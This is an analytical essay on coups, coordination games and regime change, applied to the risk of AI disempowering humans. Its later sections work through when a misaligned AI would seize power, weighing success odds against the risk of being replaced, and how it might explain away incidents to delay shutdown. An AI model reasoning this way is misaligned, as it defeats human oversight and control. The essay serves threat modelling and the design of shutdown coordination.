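Firms that adopt AI because their rivals do resemble Granovetter's rioters, but they could be following each other for either of two reasons. If AI cuts a firm's costs by a fifth whatever its rivals do, the firm is in the prisoner's dilemma that Shulman sees between the great powers, and only an enforced limit would stop it from adopting. If AI is profitable only when suppliers and customers use it too, adoption has a tipping point, and a credible announcement that everyone was going to wait might be enough to prevent it.

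*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI systems, suggests that people will probably compete with others who use AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If these human-AI teams win business even though their work fits human values less well, important work could begin to drift away from what people want, with humans taking part at every stage.

Neither kind of firm has quite the same motive as an officer in a coup. A manager who buys software doesn't think she is joining a side, so she has no reason to ask how the winners will treat her afterwards. The colonel in the first section might refuse to join if he feared a purge. Managers don't have that fear, so adoption could spread further than support for a coup usually does.

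### Who would still hold power

Davidson, who co-wrote the coups report, gave the fullest criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he described as rough notes. He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. If AI replaced workers, he argues, income would go to the humans who owned the machines and companies. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between systems that anyone can copy would push their pay down to the cost of running them, so they could save nothing. A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* expected AI to run companies while human shareholders kept most of the profits.

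Davidson applies the same reasoning to culture, where people with money would still decide what sold. As for the state, he doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power. With truthful AI advisers they would see it coming, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though AI is aligned is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Under extreme concentration of power, however, most people would also lose nearly everything.

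Kulveit replied that holding a title or owning an asset doesn't guarantee control. Property depends on a state to enforce it, and the person at the top of an institution often serves the institution more than it serves him. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Kulveit also thinks consumers are a weak check on culture, because culture largely shapes what they want. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and lets their AI inherit everything afterwards. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest.

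Davidson built a stronger version of the argument himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries, which would make agreement hard. AI systems that don't seek power, but do spend some resources on worthless aims of their own, give their users an advantage. Because people like beliefs that justify what they are doing, users come to think the AI's aims are as good as anyone's and prefer advisers that play down the danger. Beliefs tip in the AI's favour without anyone calling it a struggle, and people who refuse to use such systems lose their share of the economy.

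The critics' most practical point is that people may have time to respond. Davidson thinks a gradual problem can wait, because people will understand it better once it begins and can use AI to help solve it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. Workers who lose their jobs might interrupt it by voting or protesting. But people can only step in while they still have a way to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the loss as permanent when people have neither influence nor any realistic means of getting it back, so depending on AI is not enough by itself. An electorate that could still switch off its government's AI systems would have lost much less than one that could not.

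A commenter also objected to Kulveit's example of the king, pointing out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne. British monarchs gave up the rest of their power when Parliament asked, but only after those defeats and the execution of Louis XVI in France. The commenter similarly expects AI to take some countries by force before others surrender without a fight. If so, there would be a contest after all, and the countries that gave in later would be bandwagoning.

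## How often a seizure of power splits a country instead of settling at once

If an AI took some countries by force and the rest then gave in, the world would have tipped much as an army does in a successful coup. But some seizures of power have started long wars instead. Coups provide the best evidence of how often that happens, because political scientists have listed hundreds of them, including the failures.

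### Lists of coups

Most researchers use a list of coup attempts compiled by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), they define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, which excludes invasions, popular uprisings, rebellions and plots that never got under way. They merged 14 earlier lists, checked the entries against news archives and removed more than 800 that didn't fit. That left 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. By 2023 the list had grown to 491 attempts, and the share that succeeded had hardly changed.

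Powell and Thyne's list of coups counts an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They admit that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but it sensibly classes cases like Moscow in 1991, where the plotters displaced Gorbachev for three days, as failures. But failures range from mutinies that collapsed within hours to the first day of a civil war. The list gives each attempt's date and result but not its duration, so it doesn't show how long coups usually take.

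The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,000 events between 1945 and 2023: 443 coups that succeeded, 352 that failed and 205 conspiracies. The success rate is 56% if the conspiracies are left out and 44% if they count as failures. Researchers are still finding coups. A newer version of the list has 67 more events, 47 of them found by checking it against a dataset called Colpus.

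*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduces Colpus, a dataset that records who the plotters were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the ruling group. It separates coups that replace only the leader from coups that replace the whole regime. When a coup replaces only the leader, everyone may rally to the new one within a day because hardly anything else is at stake. Such a quick, complete victory is weak evidence about a struggle to replace the entire government.

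Powell and Thyne say that most coup attempts are bloodless. De Bruin (2019), in *Will there be blood*, found that people died in slightly under half of attempts. Few attempts kill on the scale of a war. In a standard dataset of armed conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths, Powell and Thyne found 38 events that they thought were really coups. They found four in another dataset, which covers only much bloodier civil wars.

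None of these lists gives the share of coup attempts that lead to civil war, but it can be roughly estimated from the share of civil wars that begin with a failed coup. According to Erica De Bruin's *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (2016), about 25% of civil wars begin when a state's security forces split after a failed coup. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, and a quarter of that is about 32, or 7% of Powell and Thyne's 457 coup attempts. The periods and definitions don't match, so the true figure could easily be half or double that, but it seems safe to say that a coup attempt seldom turns into a civil war.

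### Rival armed forces

Rulers who fear a coup often keep a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a party militia outside the army's command, so that no single force can seize the state. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Many earlier studies looked mainly at rulers who had used it and survived, which made it hard to tell whether it had saved them. De Bruin (2021) explains in *6+1 Questions* that she also looked at failures. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories to record how 110 countries supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed each of their security forces over fifty years.

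*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found that coups against rulers with rival forces are less likely to succeed. Rival forces might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, or they might give some soldiers a reason to fight back. The paper's statistics and 16 case studies point mainly to the soldiers' incentives.

An officer's incentives affect whether he joins the likely winner. The colonel in the first section stood to gain 10 by joining a coup that won and to lose 10 by staying loyal to a president who fell. If he instead commanded the presidential guard, and the generals would disband it after winning whichever side he took, he would also lose 10 by joining a successful coup, and he would still lose 30 by joining a failed one. He would then do better by staying loyal unless he was certain that the generals would win. Even if he believed they had a 95% chance, he would resist,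 so an announcement that nearly everyone had joined them wouldn't change his mind.

Counterbalancing also has drawbacks. In the Hamilton College interview *De Bruin book addresses hot topic*, De Bruin says it doesn't deter soldiers from attempting coups and sometimes provokes them, because the army resents the new force. Her 2018 study found that the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new security force. It also found that coup attempts against rulers with several security forces are more likely to escalate into civil war. A guard commander who keeps resisting can defeat a weak plot, but resisting a strong one can lead to war.

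The Dominican Republic shows how much depends on which side such a force takes. General Elías Wessin y Wessin commanded an armoured force near the capital that was largely independent of the army. In 1963 he helped overthrow the elected president, Juan Bosch, and nobody died. When other officers tried to bring Bosch back in April 1965, Wessin's tanks fought them, the fighting spread through the capital, and the United States sent in more than 20,000 troops.

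De Bruin limits her claims to countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. If the pattern carries over to AI, a government that bought its military AI from several suppliers would make it harder for any one system to take over, but an attempt would be more likely to end in a fight between systems.

### Leaders who exclude their rivals

Some rulers remove a dangerous partner and his followers from the government and the army instead of balancing them with another armed force. In *The Enemy Within* (2011), the political scientist Philip Roessler explained why African rulers have so often done this along ethnic lines, even though it invites rebellion. When two factions share control of the army, neither can be sure that the other won't seize everything, and each gains by striking first. An expelled group can no longer take the palace from inside, but it may still have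 a home region, weapons and a grievance, which are enough to start a war. Roessler found that excluding a group made a successful coup by its members less likely and a rebellion more likely.

Laurent Kabila took power in Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan soldiers, and a Rwandan officer became his army's chief of staff. In July 1998 Kabila ordered the Rwandans to leave. Within days, army units in the east mutinied with Rwandan support, and the war that followed drew in several neighbouring states.

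Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, uses the term "risk substitution" for the general pattern in which leaders guard against the most likely way of losing power and make other ways more likely. He thinks Congo fits it especially well. Security forces that distrust each other are also worse at fighting, so rebels may think they have a good chance of winning. Powell (2017), in *Leader survival strategies*, tested the connection on data from 1971 to 2011 and argued that it holds only under certain conditions.

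A ruler can still be better off risking a civil war than a coup, because plotters in the palace can seize power in one night, while rebels in a distant province may take years to reach the capital, if they ever do. For everyone else, the war may be much worse than the coup would have been.

### Niger, Afghanistan, Spain and Sudan

The coup in Niger in July 2023 was settled in about two days. De Bruin's findings suggest that a force with a separate chain of command makes a fight more likely, but in Niger that force, the presidential guard, was the one that rebelled. The guard held President Bazoum in his residence, where an assault might have killed him, and the army command joined the coup, citing the danger of fighting. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, threatened to restore Bazoum by force but never sent troops. No unit inside the country held out for him, so foreign troops would have had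 nobody to reinforce.

Three years later the guard was defending the government. At about one in the morning on 29 August 2026, soldiers began attacking the palace, the airport and the state television station in Niamey, and the station went off the air for just over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026). State media reported that hundreds of disaffected soldiers were involved, according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). Many were young men from the units fighting jihadists on the borders, who had worse equipment and more dangerous postings than the guard, as allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* (2026) describes. By early evening the guard had retaken the air base that the mutineers held, with the help of drones and troops from Africa Corps, a Russian force with its headquarters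 on the same base. Powell and Thyne have tentatively added the episode to their list, although the mutineers' aims were still unclear. The two sides of the army were bitterly divided, but the mutineers held little more than that one base, at the capital's airport, and only the government had foreign troops fighting for it.

The end of Afghanistan's twenty-year war in August 2021 shows how suddenly a divided country can come under one side's control. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on the 15th. Many places fell without a serious fight. For more than a year, Taliban commanders and local elders had been negotiating with government officers, offering safe passage and sometimes money to those who handed over their posts. The government officially had far more soldiers, but many had gone unpaid, and the United States was withdrawing the aircraft and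 maintenance contractors they relied on. Each surrender made the next commander's position look more hopeless. The exception was the Panjshir valley, a mountain stronghold with its own leaders, which held out until early September.

The Spanish army split in July 1936. Officers in Spanish Morocco rebelled on 17 July, and mainland garrisons followed over the next three days. Only one of the eight generals commanding the mainland divisions joined the rising, so it lacked the support from the top that makes coups likely to succeed. The rebels won where local officers overpowered their superiors, as in Burgos, and lost where the police stayed loyal and workers got weapons, as in Barcelona. Within a week the rebels held much of the north and west, and the government held Madrid, most of the industry and the Mediterranean coast.

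The rebels' best troops were stuck in Morocco because sailors had mutinied against their officers and the fleet was blocking the Strait of Gibraltar. German and Italian aircraft carried thousands of the soldiers across. The Soviet Union soon began supplying the government. The war lasted until 1 April 1939.

Sudan's war grew directly out of counterbalancing. President Omar al-Bashir built up the Rapid Support Forces, a militia with origins in the Darfur war, partly to protect himself from his own army. In April 2019 the army and the militia removed him together, and in October 2021 they pushed out the civilians who had been sharing power. That left two separate armed forces in control of the state. The army wanted to absorb the militia within about two years, and the militia's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, wanted ten. After a merger, he would have had no way to make the generals keep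 their promises to him, which is the commitment problem that Christia describes in civil wars. Fighting began in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. The army recaptured the city in March 2025, and the militia took El Fasher, the army's last major base in Darfur, that October. Egypt has backed the army. UN experts found credible evidence that the United Arab Emirates had armed the militia, which the Emirates deny.

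| | Separate commands | Territory | Outside supply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Niger, 2023 | Guard and army, but the army command joined the guard | Only the capital was in play | None reached the president | Settled in two days |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Two hostile armies | Both sides held some | The government was losing its supplier | Kabul fell nine days after the first provincial capital |
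| Spain, 1936 | Garrisons and police chose separately | Each side held whole regions | Both sides had suppliers | Nearly three years of war |
| Sudan, 2023 | Army and militia under rival generals | Each side held whole regions | Both sides had suppliers | No winner by late 2025, after two and a half years of war |

All four cases had separate commands, so separate commands can't be enough to cause a long war. Territory gave the losing side somewhere to regroup, and in both long wars outsiders kept both sides armed. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially when their outcomes are already known. Outside supply may also partly result from the stalemate, since foreign governments prefer to back a side that has survived the first weeks.

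A misaligned AI confined to one company's data centres would be in roughly the position of the mutineers in Niamey, surrounded and easy to locate. It would be much harder to dislodge if a government were sheltering it, as Shulman thinks some might. It would then have computers and power stations that its opponents couldn't reach without a war, and its opponents would still have their own, which looks more like the split in Spain.

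### How much a lead is worth

Economists have a simple formula for how far a lead in strength turns into a likely victory, which they call a contest success function. In the version that Gordon Tullock made popular, a side with strength *A* facing a side with strength *B* wins with probability

*p* = *A*ᵐ / (*A*ᵐ + *B*ᵐ)

where *m* measures how decisive the contest is. If *m* is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. Double the enemy's strength then gives 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. If *m* is 5, the same advantage gives 32 / (32 + 1), or 97%.

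| Advantage | Decisiveness 1 | Decisiveness 2 | Decisiveness 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 55% | 62% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 97% |
| 5 to 1 | 83% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The colonel in the first section joined a coup once he thought it had more than a 60% chance of success. In a contest with a decisiveness of 1, the plotters would need to be one and a half times as strong as the loyalists before he joined. With a decisiveness of 5, they would need to be only about 8% stronger. Suppose the army starts evenly divided, with 50 units on each side, and five loyal units defect. With a decisiveness of 1, the plotters' chance of winning rises to 55%, and the colonel stays loyal. With a decisiveness of 5, it rises to 73%, so he defects, as does every officer with a similar threshold. A bandwagon therefore starts more easily in a decisive contest, because each defection changes the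 odds more.

The formula treats the struggle as one contest, but in Spain each garrison town had its own. Suppose the plotters have twice the loyalists' strength in each of ten towns, and no town's outcome affects another's. With a decisiveness of 1, the plotters win all ten less than 2% of the time, and the most likely result is that they take seven and the government keeps three. With a decisiveness of 5, they take all ten about 74% of the time. If every town instead follows the capital, then with a decisiveness of 1 the plotters win all ten 67% of the time and lose all ten otherwise. A modest advantage can thus produce either a split or a clean sweep, depending on whether people in each town know and care what has happened in the others.

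Jack Hirshleifer, who did much to develop these models, argued in 1995 that rivals with no government above them can coexist only if fighting isn't too decisive. AI might make fighting more decisive. Software that disabled a whole army's communications at once, or the accurate weapons in Shulman's scenario, could turn a small lead into a rout. But new weapons can also help the defence. In Ukraine, both sides' drones made it dangerous to gather troops for an attack, and the front moved slowly through 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows what value of *m* would fit a struggle against an AI, and the formula doesn't predict how long the struggle would take.

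### Choosing the moment

If plotters wait for odds that justify the risk, as Capozza argues, making governments harder to overthrow should reduce the number of coup attempts but not their success rate. The record partly fits this prediction. Attempts became much rarer after the 1960s, and between 1950 and 2010 the success rate was between 46% and 56% in every region except Europe, where there were only 12 attempts. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, but if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least 12 would succeed about one time in eight.

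De Bruin's findings fit this argument poorly. If plotters always waited for the same odds, rival forces would reduce the number of attempts but not change the success rate. She found fewer successes but no fewer attempts. Perhaps plotters underestimate how hard a guard will fight. They may also accept worse odds when waiting is dangerous. An army that sees the president building a new force has good reason to act before that force is ready, which would explain the extra attempts in the following year.

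An AI would face the same choice between acting now and waiting, and it might be more patient. Suppose that an attempt today would succeed 60% of the time, and that each year of waiting adds 10 points as people give the AI more work and access, up to 99% in the fourth year. Suppose also that each year people might discover its aims or replace it with a newer model. Its chance of ending up in power is the chance that it survives the wait, multiplied by the chance that the attempt then succeeds.

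| Years it waits | Chance the attempt succeeds | Overall chance, 5% yearly risk | Overall chance, 20% yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 70% | 67% | 56% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% | 51% |
| 3 | 90% | 77% | 46% |
| 4 | 99% | 81% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 77% | 32% |

If the AI's yearly risk of being replaced is 5%, it should wait four years and strike when it is nearly sure to win. If the risk is 20%, it should strike at once and accept a 40% chance of failure. Striking at once becomes the better choice when the yearly risk is above about 14%. These figures are invented, and they ignore the harm a failed attempt would do to the AI. If it feared that harm more than being replaced, it would wait longer or never try.

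An AI that expected a newer model to replace it within months might therefore try to seize power early and openly, even at poor odds. People would then have a fair chance of stopping it, but a drawn-out fight would also be more likely. An AI that felt safe could look harmless for years, and when it did make an attempt, hardly anyone might be able to resist. Frequent replacement and close inspection would make waiting less attractive, but would also provoke some early attempts.

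The figure of one in fourteen is a limited guide to AI because it comes from human plotters, who mostly acted at about even odds, often hurrying for fear of arrest. An AI that acted only when it was 99% sure of success would fail far less often and probably split fewer countries, provided it judged its chances correctly. But it would have little evidence to judge them by. Spain's rebels in 1936 had seen a general take power almost without bloodshed in 1923, and they didn't plan for a war of nearly three years.

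## Public signals and the mathematics of joining

Plotters can misjudge their chances badly because nobody knows exactly how strong a government is until somebody attacks it. Each officer forms his own impression, perhaps from barracks gossip or a friend in a ministry, and has to guess what the others think. Game theorists model this as a global game, in which everyone chooses at the same moment. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys the theory, which began with a 1993 paper by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme.

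### One cutoff

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out the standard version of the model. A regime's strength, θ, is the share of officers who must attack to bring it down, so a regime of strength 0.6 falls if at least 60% of them attack. An officer who attacks loses *c* whatever happens and gains 1 if the regime falls. An officer who stays out gains and loses nothing. He should therefore attack if he thinks the chance of success is at least *c*.

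Suppose first that θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1. Then either everybody attacks and the regime falls, or nobody attacks and it survives. In both cases each officer has made his best choice given what the others did, so the theory doesn't determine which will happen.

Now suppose that each officer sees only a private signal, which is θ plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the noise, and the officers have nothing else to go on. Each attacks if his signal is below a cutoff, *x*∗. Write Φ(*z*) for the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. The share of officers attacking is then Φ((*x*∗ − θ)/σ), and two equations fix the result:

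Φ((*x*∗ − θ∗)/σ) = θ∗

Φ((θ∗ − *x*∗)/σ) = *c*

The first equation describes θ∗, the strongest regime that still falls, where just enough officers have signals below the cutoff to bring it down. The second describes an officer whose signal is *x*∗. He puts the chance of success at *c*, so he is indifferent between joining and staying out. Because a bell curve is symmetrical, the two left-hand sides add to 1, which gives θ∗ = 1 − *c*. This result doesn't depend on the noise, as Edmond (2007) points out in *Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change*.

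If *c* is 0.3, every regime weaker than 0.7 falls and every stronger one survives. The colonel in the first section needed a 60% chance of success before he would join, so his *c* is 0.6. An army of such colonels would bring down a government only if 40% of them were enough to topple it. If the generals' threats cut their threshold to 37.5%, they would bring down any government that 62.5% of them could topple.

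Morris and Shin give a simpler way to see the result. An officer at the cutoff has no idea whether he is more or less optimistic than his colleagues, so he may as well treat every turnout, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that at least 70% attack is then 30%, just enough to cover a cost of 0.3.

Private signals leave only one outcome because some officers will attack whatever the others do. An officer whose signal suggests that the regime would collapse without a push can attack safely. With a noise of 0.05, such officers alone bring down any regime weaker than about 0.09. Knowing this, officers with slightly higher signals attack too, which brings down regimes up to 0.17, then 0.23. The same reasoning works from the other end. Nobody attacks a regime that looks invincible, so regimes above 0.95 survive, then those above 0.91, then 0.88. The two lines of reasoning eventually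 meet at 0.7.

### Precise and vague information

Noise has no effect on which regimes fall in this version of the model, but it has a large effect on how many officers end up on the winning side. With *c* at 0.3, the shares attacking are:

| Regime's strength | Precise signals (noise 0.05) | Vague signals (noise 0.5) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 99% | 77% | Falls |
| 0.7 | 70% | 70% | Just falls |
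| 0.8 | 7% | 63% | Survives |

When officers have precise information, either nearly all of them try to overthrow the regime or nearly none do. Vague information can leave the country with a large group of armed officers on the losing side, because the regime can fall with almost a quarter of its officers still loyal, or survive after most of them have tried to overthrow it.

The model assumes that the prize can't be divided, so it can't show that power ends up undivided. The regime either falls or survives, and each attacker gets the same reward however many others join. The model therefore doesn't describe Riker's politicians, who want as few partners as possible. It also has only one round, so it can't show how fast a struggle ends.

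In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, officers can attack more than once. After a failed attack, everybody knows that the regime was strong enough to survive it, which means a strength above 0.7 when *c* is 0.3. If officers learn nothing more, nobody attacks again. If they keep receiving new private information, further attacks become possible, though there may be long quiet periods first. The regime's strength may then determine whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts.

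### When everyone hears the same thing

A broadcast, unlike gossip, can create common knowledge. Suppose the officers also hear a public estimate of the regime's strength. If that estimate is accurate enough, more than one outcome becomes possible again. This happens exactly when the private noise divided by the square of the public noise is more than the square root of 2π, or about 2.5. If the private noise is 0.05, the public noise has to be below about 0.14, so a public estimate can have this effect even when it is less accurate than each officer's private information.

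Solving the equations with *c* at 0.3 and private noise at 0.05 gives these results:

| Public estimate of strength | Regimes that fall if the public noise is 0.1 | Regimes that fall if the public noise is 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Nearly all that an attack could bring down | Those below 0.87 |
| 0.6 | Nearly all or hardly any | Those below 0.78 |
| 0.8 | Hardly any | Those below 0.63 |

With private signals alone, a regime of strength 0.6 falls and one of strength 0.8 survives. With the more accurate public estimate, both regimes have the same outcome, which depends on what that estimate is. An officer whose private signal is 0.6 when the public estimate is 0.8 combines the two and puts the regime's strength at 0.64, weak enough for it to fall if the others attacked. But he knows the others have also heard 0.8, so he expects them to stay out, and he stays out too.

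This is why Morris and Shin think that people who seem to overreact to public news may be behaving sensibly. Financial markets jump when a central banker says something everyone already knew, because traders have now learned what other traders will be thinking about. In a coup, an announcement can have the same effect without telling anyone much about the balance of forces. This is close to Singh's claim about radio stations, except that an estimate of 0.6 leaves both outcomes open, and the theory then doesn't predict which one people will settle on.

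### Protests

Protests are also public signals. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) models citizens deciding whether to protest and members of the elite deciding whether to back a coup. Each group has to coordinate among its own members. The elite learn something from a large protest about how well the leader can withstand a challenge. Each member also knows that the others have seen the protest, so they react more strongly than the information about the leader alone would justify.

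The model implies that protests should encourage coups more where the press is free, because a protest by well-informed citizens is better evidence about the leader. Casper and Tyson tested this with cross-country data and found that mass protests made a coup attempt more likely, especially where the press was free. According to The Journalist's Resource, they describe the change from a partly free press to a fully free one as "almost four times bigger", apparently compared with the step from an unfree press to a partly free one. They think Libya's tight censorship in 2011 protected Muammar Gaddafi from a coup, though rebels overthrew him with NATO's help.

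The pattern has other possible explanations. Officers may use protests as an excuse for a coup they already wanted, and a free press gives them a better excuse. Soldiers may also turn on a president to avoid firing on crowds, as in Egypt in 2011.

Free media can also bring people out to defend a ruler. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, argue that this is why some dictators tolerate a partly free press. The Soviet public learned of Nikita Khrushchev's removal in 1964 only after his successors had secured their positions, so nobody had a chance to protest. But the paper's model also implies that a coup by insiders is a signal. Citizens may conclude that people who knew the ruler well had good reason to remove him, and so stay at home.

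### Propaganda

A regime can also tamper with private signals. In Edmond's model, it can secretly make itself look stronger, for example by pressuring editors or forcing reluctant generals to stand on parade. Citizens know this happens but can't see how much.

With precise signals and a cost of 0.3, a regime of strength 0.69 is just weak enough to fall, and about 77% of citizens attack it. If it could add 0.05 to everyone's signal without anyone suspecting, only 39% would attack, and it would survive. Rational citizens do suspect exaggeration, and if every regime added 0.05, they would subtract it. But regimes exaggerate by different amounts, and a doomed one has no reason to pay for propaganda. A citizen who sees a signal of 0.74 therefore can't tell a strong regime from a weak one with effective propaganda, and he knows that his neighbours can't either.

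Edmond finds that manipulation works best when signals are precise, because most people then see nearly the same exaggerated picture of the regime's strength and expect the others to act on it. He suggested that the internet might threaten dictators less than people supposed. His result depends on the manipulation being hidden. A visible step, such as closing a newspaper, would be a public signal and might reveal weakness.

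Opponents can use propaganda too. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's model (*Public Communication in Regime Change games*, 2026), when a regime is close to collapse, the opposition makes propaganda and the regime doesn't. The opposition makes more of it when citizens have precise private signals, and less when attacking is costly.

### A test on real coups

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, fitted a global game to the Cline Center's coups in about 130 countries between 1950 and 2021. To estimate the noise, they needed to know how many people had joined each coup, which the list doesn't record. They used the type of coup instead. They assumed that fewer than 10% of possible participants joined the coups labelled conspiracies, that more than 90% joined the popular ones, and that the rest fell somewhere between. Counting each country at most once a year,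 they found:

| Assumed support | Coups | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 198 | 0 |
| In between | 559 | 305 (55%) |
| Strong | 82 | 71 (87%) |

The estimated noise in people's impressions of a regime was between about 1 and 1.75, on a scale where the strength of otherwise similar regimes varies by 1. These impressions were thus at least as uncertain as the regime's strength was to begin with, and far less precise than the signals that lead either everyone or nobody to attack. If that is right, most coups leave many people on the losing side.

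But the estimate depends heavily on the labels. The Cline Center counts conspiracies separately from successful and failed coups, so the first row probably shows only that plots that never got going didn't succeed. Two-thirds of the coups are in the middle row, where a coup that 15% joined looks the same as one that 85% joined, so the data don't rule out near-unanimity in many of them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the noise estimate changes when they move the cut-off points.

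They also used the fitted model to estimate what would have happened if people had had more reliable information. The number of successful coups hardly changed (from 173 to 173.4 on average), while the number of failed popular coups fell from three to about one. These changes are tiny, but they fit the theory, in which better information mainly keeps people from joining a losing side.

Laboratory experiments have given the theory only limited support, according to Baker and colleagues, and one found that people often behave as if they thought only a few steps ahead. That would matter in the example above, because three rounds of reasoning settle the outcome only for regimes weaker than 0.23 or stronger than 0.88. Morris and Shin would answer that officers don't need to go through the rounds if treating all turnouts as equally likely leads them to the same choice. Officers might follow that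 rule out of habit, but forming a habit takes practice, and few people have taken part in more than one coup.

### Madrid, 1981, and Istanbul, 2016

Defenders, like plotters, can use a broadcast. In the early evening of 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the Spanish parliament and took the deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. The plotters had encouraged other officers to believe that King Juan Carlos supported them, and several regional commanders waited for some hours to see what would happen. Soldiers occupied the state television's headquarters for part of the evening.

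The king spent the evening telephoning the commanders. At about a quarter past one in the morning, he appeared on television in uniform and said that the Crown would not tolerate an attempt to stop the democratic process by force. He also read out his order to all the regional commanders about maintaining constitutional order. Each commander already knew what the king had told him, and from the broadcast he learned what the king had told the others and that the whole country had heard it. Milans del Bosch withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

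Boleslavsky and colleagues list Spain among the coups that mass protests helped defeat, but the mass demonstrations took place on 27 February, after the coup had ended. The king's telephone calls are a more plausible alternative to his broadcast as an explanation for the coup's failure. He had secured the support of most of the commanders before he appeared on television, so the broadcast may have confirmed a result that private conversations had largely decided.

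In Turkey, crowds played a much larger part. On the night of 15 July 2016, soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus, and tanks and jets appeared in Ankara and Istanbul. Shortly after midnight a newsreader on state television read out the plotters' statement. Within about half an hour the private channel CNN Türk showed President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan speaking by video call, on a phone the presenter held up to the camera. He asked people to gather in squares and at airports. Mosques repeated his appeal over loudspeakers, and crowds surrounded soldiers and tanks. About 250 people died resisting the coup. By morning most of the soldiers on the Bosphorus Bridge had surrendered.

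Before Erdoğan spoke, the prime minister had said on television that only part of the army was involved, and most senior commanders never joined. Either might have been enough to defeat the coup. But the call for crowds came from Erdoğan, and the plotters had no public figure who could answer him. Like the committee in Moscow in August 1991, they had captured the state broadcaster but did not control what the country heard.

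### Why a tweet isn't a broadcast

Erdoğan made his call on an ordinary phone app, but it reached the country because a television channel showed it. At dawn on 30 April 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó posted a video online asking the army to abandon President Nicolás Maduro. The attempt failed within 12 hours (Sabatini 2019, *In Venezuela, Waiting for Guaidó*), and ministers including the defence minister declared their support for Maduro.

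Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* quotes Singh's explanation. Unlike someone listening to a broadcast, an officer who sees a tweet doesn't know who else in the army has seen it, and has good reason to think that few have. Following an opposition leader's account could attract the attention of military intelligence. Even a viral tweet takes many hours to spread, and the coup may be over by then. In the GZERO Media interview *Why Juan Guaidó's Coup Failed*, Singh also asked who would be reading Twitter at five in the morning.

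It is hard to tell how much Twitter contributed to Guaidó's failure. Singh noted that the soldiers behind him in the video were of low rank and that a general beside him would have been more convincing. The same video might have failed on national television too. Television has also lost some of its advantage, because many younger officers no longer watch it live. The best modern equivalent may be the emergency alert that some governments can send to every phone in an area at once, since everyone can hear the other phones sound.

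### Signals in a struggle with an AI

In a struggle with an AI, the people who could shut it down take the place of the attacking officers. θ is the share of the relevant officials, engineers and firms who must act to stop it, and *c* is what each of them loses by acting, such as business or a career. If *c* is 0.6, they will stop the AI only if 40% of them are enough to do it. Promising not to punish an engineer who shuts a system down in good faith might lower *c* to 0.3, and they would then stop any AI that 70% of them could stop. In theory, this works without a public announcement, as long as everybody knows there is an AI to stop.

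If the advance were hidden, people would not have that knowledge. Suppose they put the chance that the AI is dangerous at 50%. Success is then worth 0.5 to them on average, so with a cost of 0.3 they need a 60% chance of success before they act, and the strength of the strongest AI they will stop falls from 0.7 to 0.4. If they put the chance of danger at 20%, success is worth only 0.2, which is less than the cost, and nobody acts even if sure that everyone else will.

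An AI that could explain away each incident as a bug or a misconfigured server might delay a response for longer than its real strength would allow. Private doubts wouldn't end the delay. Ten regulators who were each 90% sure that something was wrong might all wait if each believed that the other nine were only 20% sure. A joint inspection or a published log could make the problem common knowledge among them.

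AI can also forge messages. In 2016, Erdoğan's face on a phone screen was good evidence that he was alive and free. In March 2022, hackers put a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on a television channel's website, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was crude, the government had warned people two weeks earlier to expect such a forgery, and Zelensky quickly posted a denial. A better forgery, sent while the real president was out of contact, would be much harder to correct.

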